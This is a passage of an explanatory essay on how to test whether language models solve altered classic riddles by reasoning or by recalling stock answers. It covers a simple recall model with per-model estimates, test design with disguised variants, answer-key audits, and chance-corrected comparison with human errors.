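Prior confidence also matters. Using the rates in the top row, a researcher who was 90% sure that the model had the ability would still be 75% sure after a failure. So two people who start with different levels of confidence can both reason correctly about the same failure and still disagree.

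Success on a famous original puzzle is often weak evidence of ability too. If half of models have the ability, 95% of those solve the puzzle, and 90% of the rest remember the answer, then success raises the chance that a model has the ability only from 50% to 51%. An altered version is worth testing because memory can't help with it, provided that the alteration hasn't introduced another reason to fail.

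### Two kinds of distribution shift

Critics usually want to conclude something about generalisation, meaning how well a model would do on problems unlike those it learned from. They can differ in two ways. The mix of problems may change while each familiar form keeps its usual solution, as when a word problem has new names or larger numbers. Or a familiar form may have a different solution, as when the cowboy leaves on Monday.

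With F for a problem's form and Y for the solution that is right for it, the training data have a distribution that splits into two parts:

P(F, Y) = P(F) × P(Y | F)

Variants that keep the original answer mainly change P(F), how often each form appears, while variants with a different answer change P(Y | F), how often a given solution goes with a given form.

Whether the second part has changed depends on how much of the problem the solver takes in. For someone who reads every word, the right answer is the same as before, because a stay from Friday to Monday always lasted three days. The answer has changed only for a solver that goes by the general look of the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues mention a similar test in which vision models were shown two lines drawn like a well-known optical illusion that makes equal lines seem unequal. The models reported an illusion, although the lines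 really did differ in length.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that models are statistically rational to expect a trick, because nearly all riddle-like questions online have one. They reply that, whatever the habit is called, the models still failed to check whether this question had a trick. The defence explains why a model would acquire the habit and why it does little harm on ordinary riddles. It is less convincing as a defence of the wrong answer, since the question contains the word "Monday", which is enough to answer it correctly.

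A model that fails on an altered problem may not fail on unfamiliar ones, because they have no stock answer to recall. Models scored higher on Malek and colleagues' easy puzzles when the puzzles' origin was disguised, and the best models of late 2026 make few mistakes on simple, newly written questions. Altered classics better indicate how models will handle cases that look routine but aren't, such as a standard contract with one unusual clause.

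### A simple model of recall

A little algebra can help separate recall from problem-solving. Suppose a solver gives the stock answer with probability r. Otherwise it works the problem out, and is right with probability q. The stock answer is right for the original and wrong for the variant, so:

- accuracy on originals = r + (1 − r)q
- accuracy on variants = (1 − r)q

Subtracting the accuracy on altered problems from the accuracy on genuine ones gives r. In the riddle study, the models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, so r = 0.849 − 0.507 = 0.34 and q = 0.507 ÷ 0.658 = 0.77. On this account, the models used the stock answer about a third of the time and solved 77% of the riddles they tried to work out.

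For people, the same subtraction gives 0.505 − 0.805 = −0.30. A probability can't be negative, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be false for people. It assumes that:

- recall always gives the right answer to the original and the wrong answer to the variant
- the solver relies on recall equally often for both versions
- the two versions are equally hard for a solver that works them out

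The last assumption clearly fails, because most participants had to work out both versions and the genuine riddles were much harder.

If the altered riddles were also easier for the models to work out, r must be higher than 0.34. It can't be higher than 0.49, because at 0.49 the models would be solving every altered riddle they tried to work out. In about 45% of their answers to altered riddles, the models went wrong by looking for a trick. That is within the range, but some of those errors may come from inventing a new trick rather than recalling the old one.

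The original assumptions give quite different pictures of individual models:

| Model | Recall (r) | Success when working it out (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

According to these estimates, Opus is better than Haiku at working riddles out but relies on recall far more often. Haiku's higher score on the altered riddles therefore doesn't show that it reasons better. The estimates are rough because they come from only 30 pairs of riddles.

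Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles offer a partial check. If the disguise prevents recall, accuracy on the disguised versions should equal q. Their nine models averaged 68% on the originals and 52% on the easy versions, which gives r = 0.16 and predicts 62% on the disguised versions. This matches the actual average, and the prediction for each model was within ten percentage points of its actual score. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the altered versions were easier by design and how the researchers selected both sets affected the scores.

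### What a sound test needs

A better test would disguise both versions, so that each puzzle has four forms: the original, the variant and a disguised copy of each. The disguised copies measure how hard the two versions are when recall can't help, so the researcher no longer has to assume that they are equally hard. Writing q₁ for accuracy on the disguised originals and q₂ for accuracy on the disguised variants, there are two separate estimates of recall:

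- from the originals: r = (accuracy − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₁)
- from the variants: r = 1 − accuracy ÷ q₂

Suppose a model solves 82% of the originals, 70% of the disguised originals, 54% of the variants and 90% of the disguised variants. Both formulas then give r = 0.4, and we would expect them to agree if the model were relying on recall. If the estimates were far apart, the model might be relying on recall more for one version than for the other, or the disguise might not have worked.

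Even with matched versions, the answer key has to be right. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine existing tests of models. On average, the participants' answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test about supportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its answer key labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

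Ying and colleagues chose tests on subjective matters such as humour and morality, so logic puzzles would probably do better. But the stew question had an official answer that almost nobody gave, and the drop that irrelevant clauses caused disappeared after an audit removed the ambiguous ones. So researchers should have people check each altered problem before testing models on it. Where experts disagree about the right answer, as they do for the selection task, researchers should state which standard they use when they report results.

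The human participants also need to know the original riddles, and very few did in the riddle study. An experimenter could teach each participant half the riddles, wait a week or more and then test altered versions of all of them. If participants do worse on altered versions of the riddles they learned than on the others, recall has misled them too. Assigning the riddles at random would rule out differences between people who know riddles and people who don't as an explanation.

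Giving people and models equal time is harder. Researchers can test both under several limits, from requiring an immediate answer to allowing unlimited time, and compare how quickly the errors disappear as the limits loosen. They should also give both the same instructions and examples, and mix original and altered problems in the same way.

Researchers should publish results for each problem. If a solver's score falls from 80 correct answers to 70, it may have failed ten problems it had solved before, or it may have failed 25 and solved 15 that it had previously missed. The second pattern is a much stronger sign that the changes affected the solver. Comparisons between people and models need the same detail. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors and uncertainty.

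To measure shared errors, a researcher has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two solvers are each right on 80% of problems and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. Doing this separately for originals and variants would show whether changes that mislead a model tend to mislead people on the same puzzles.
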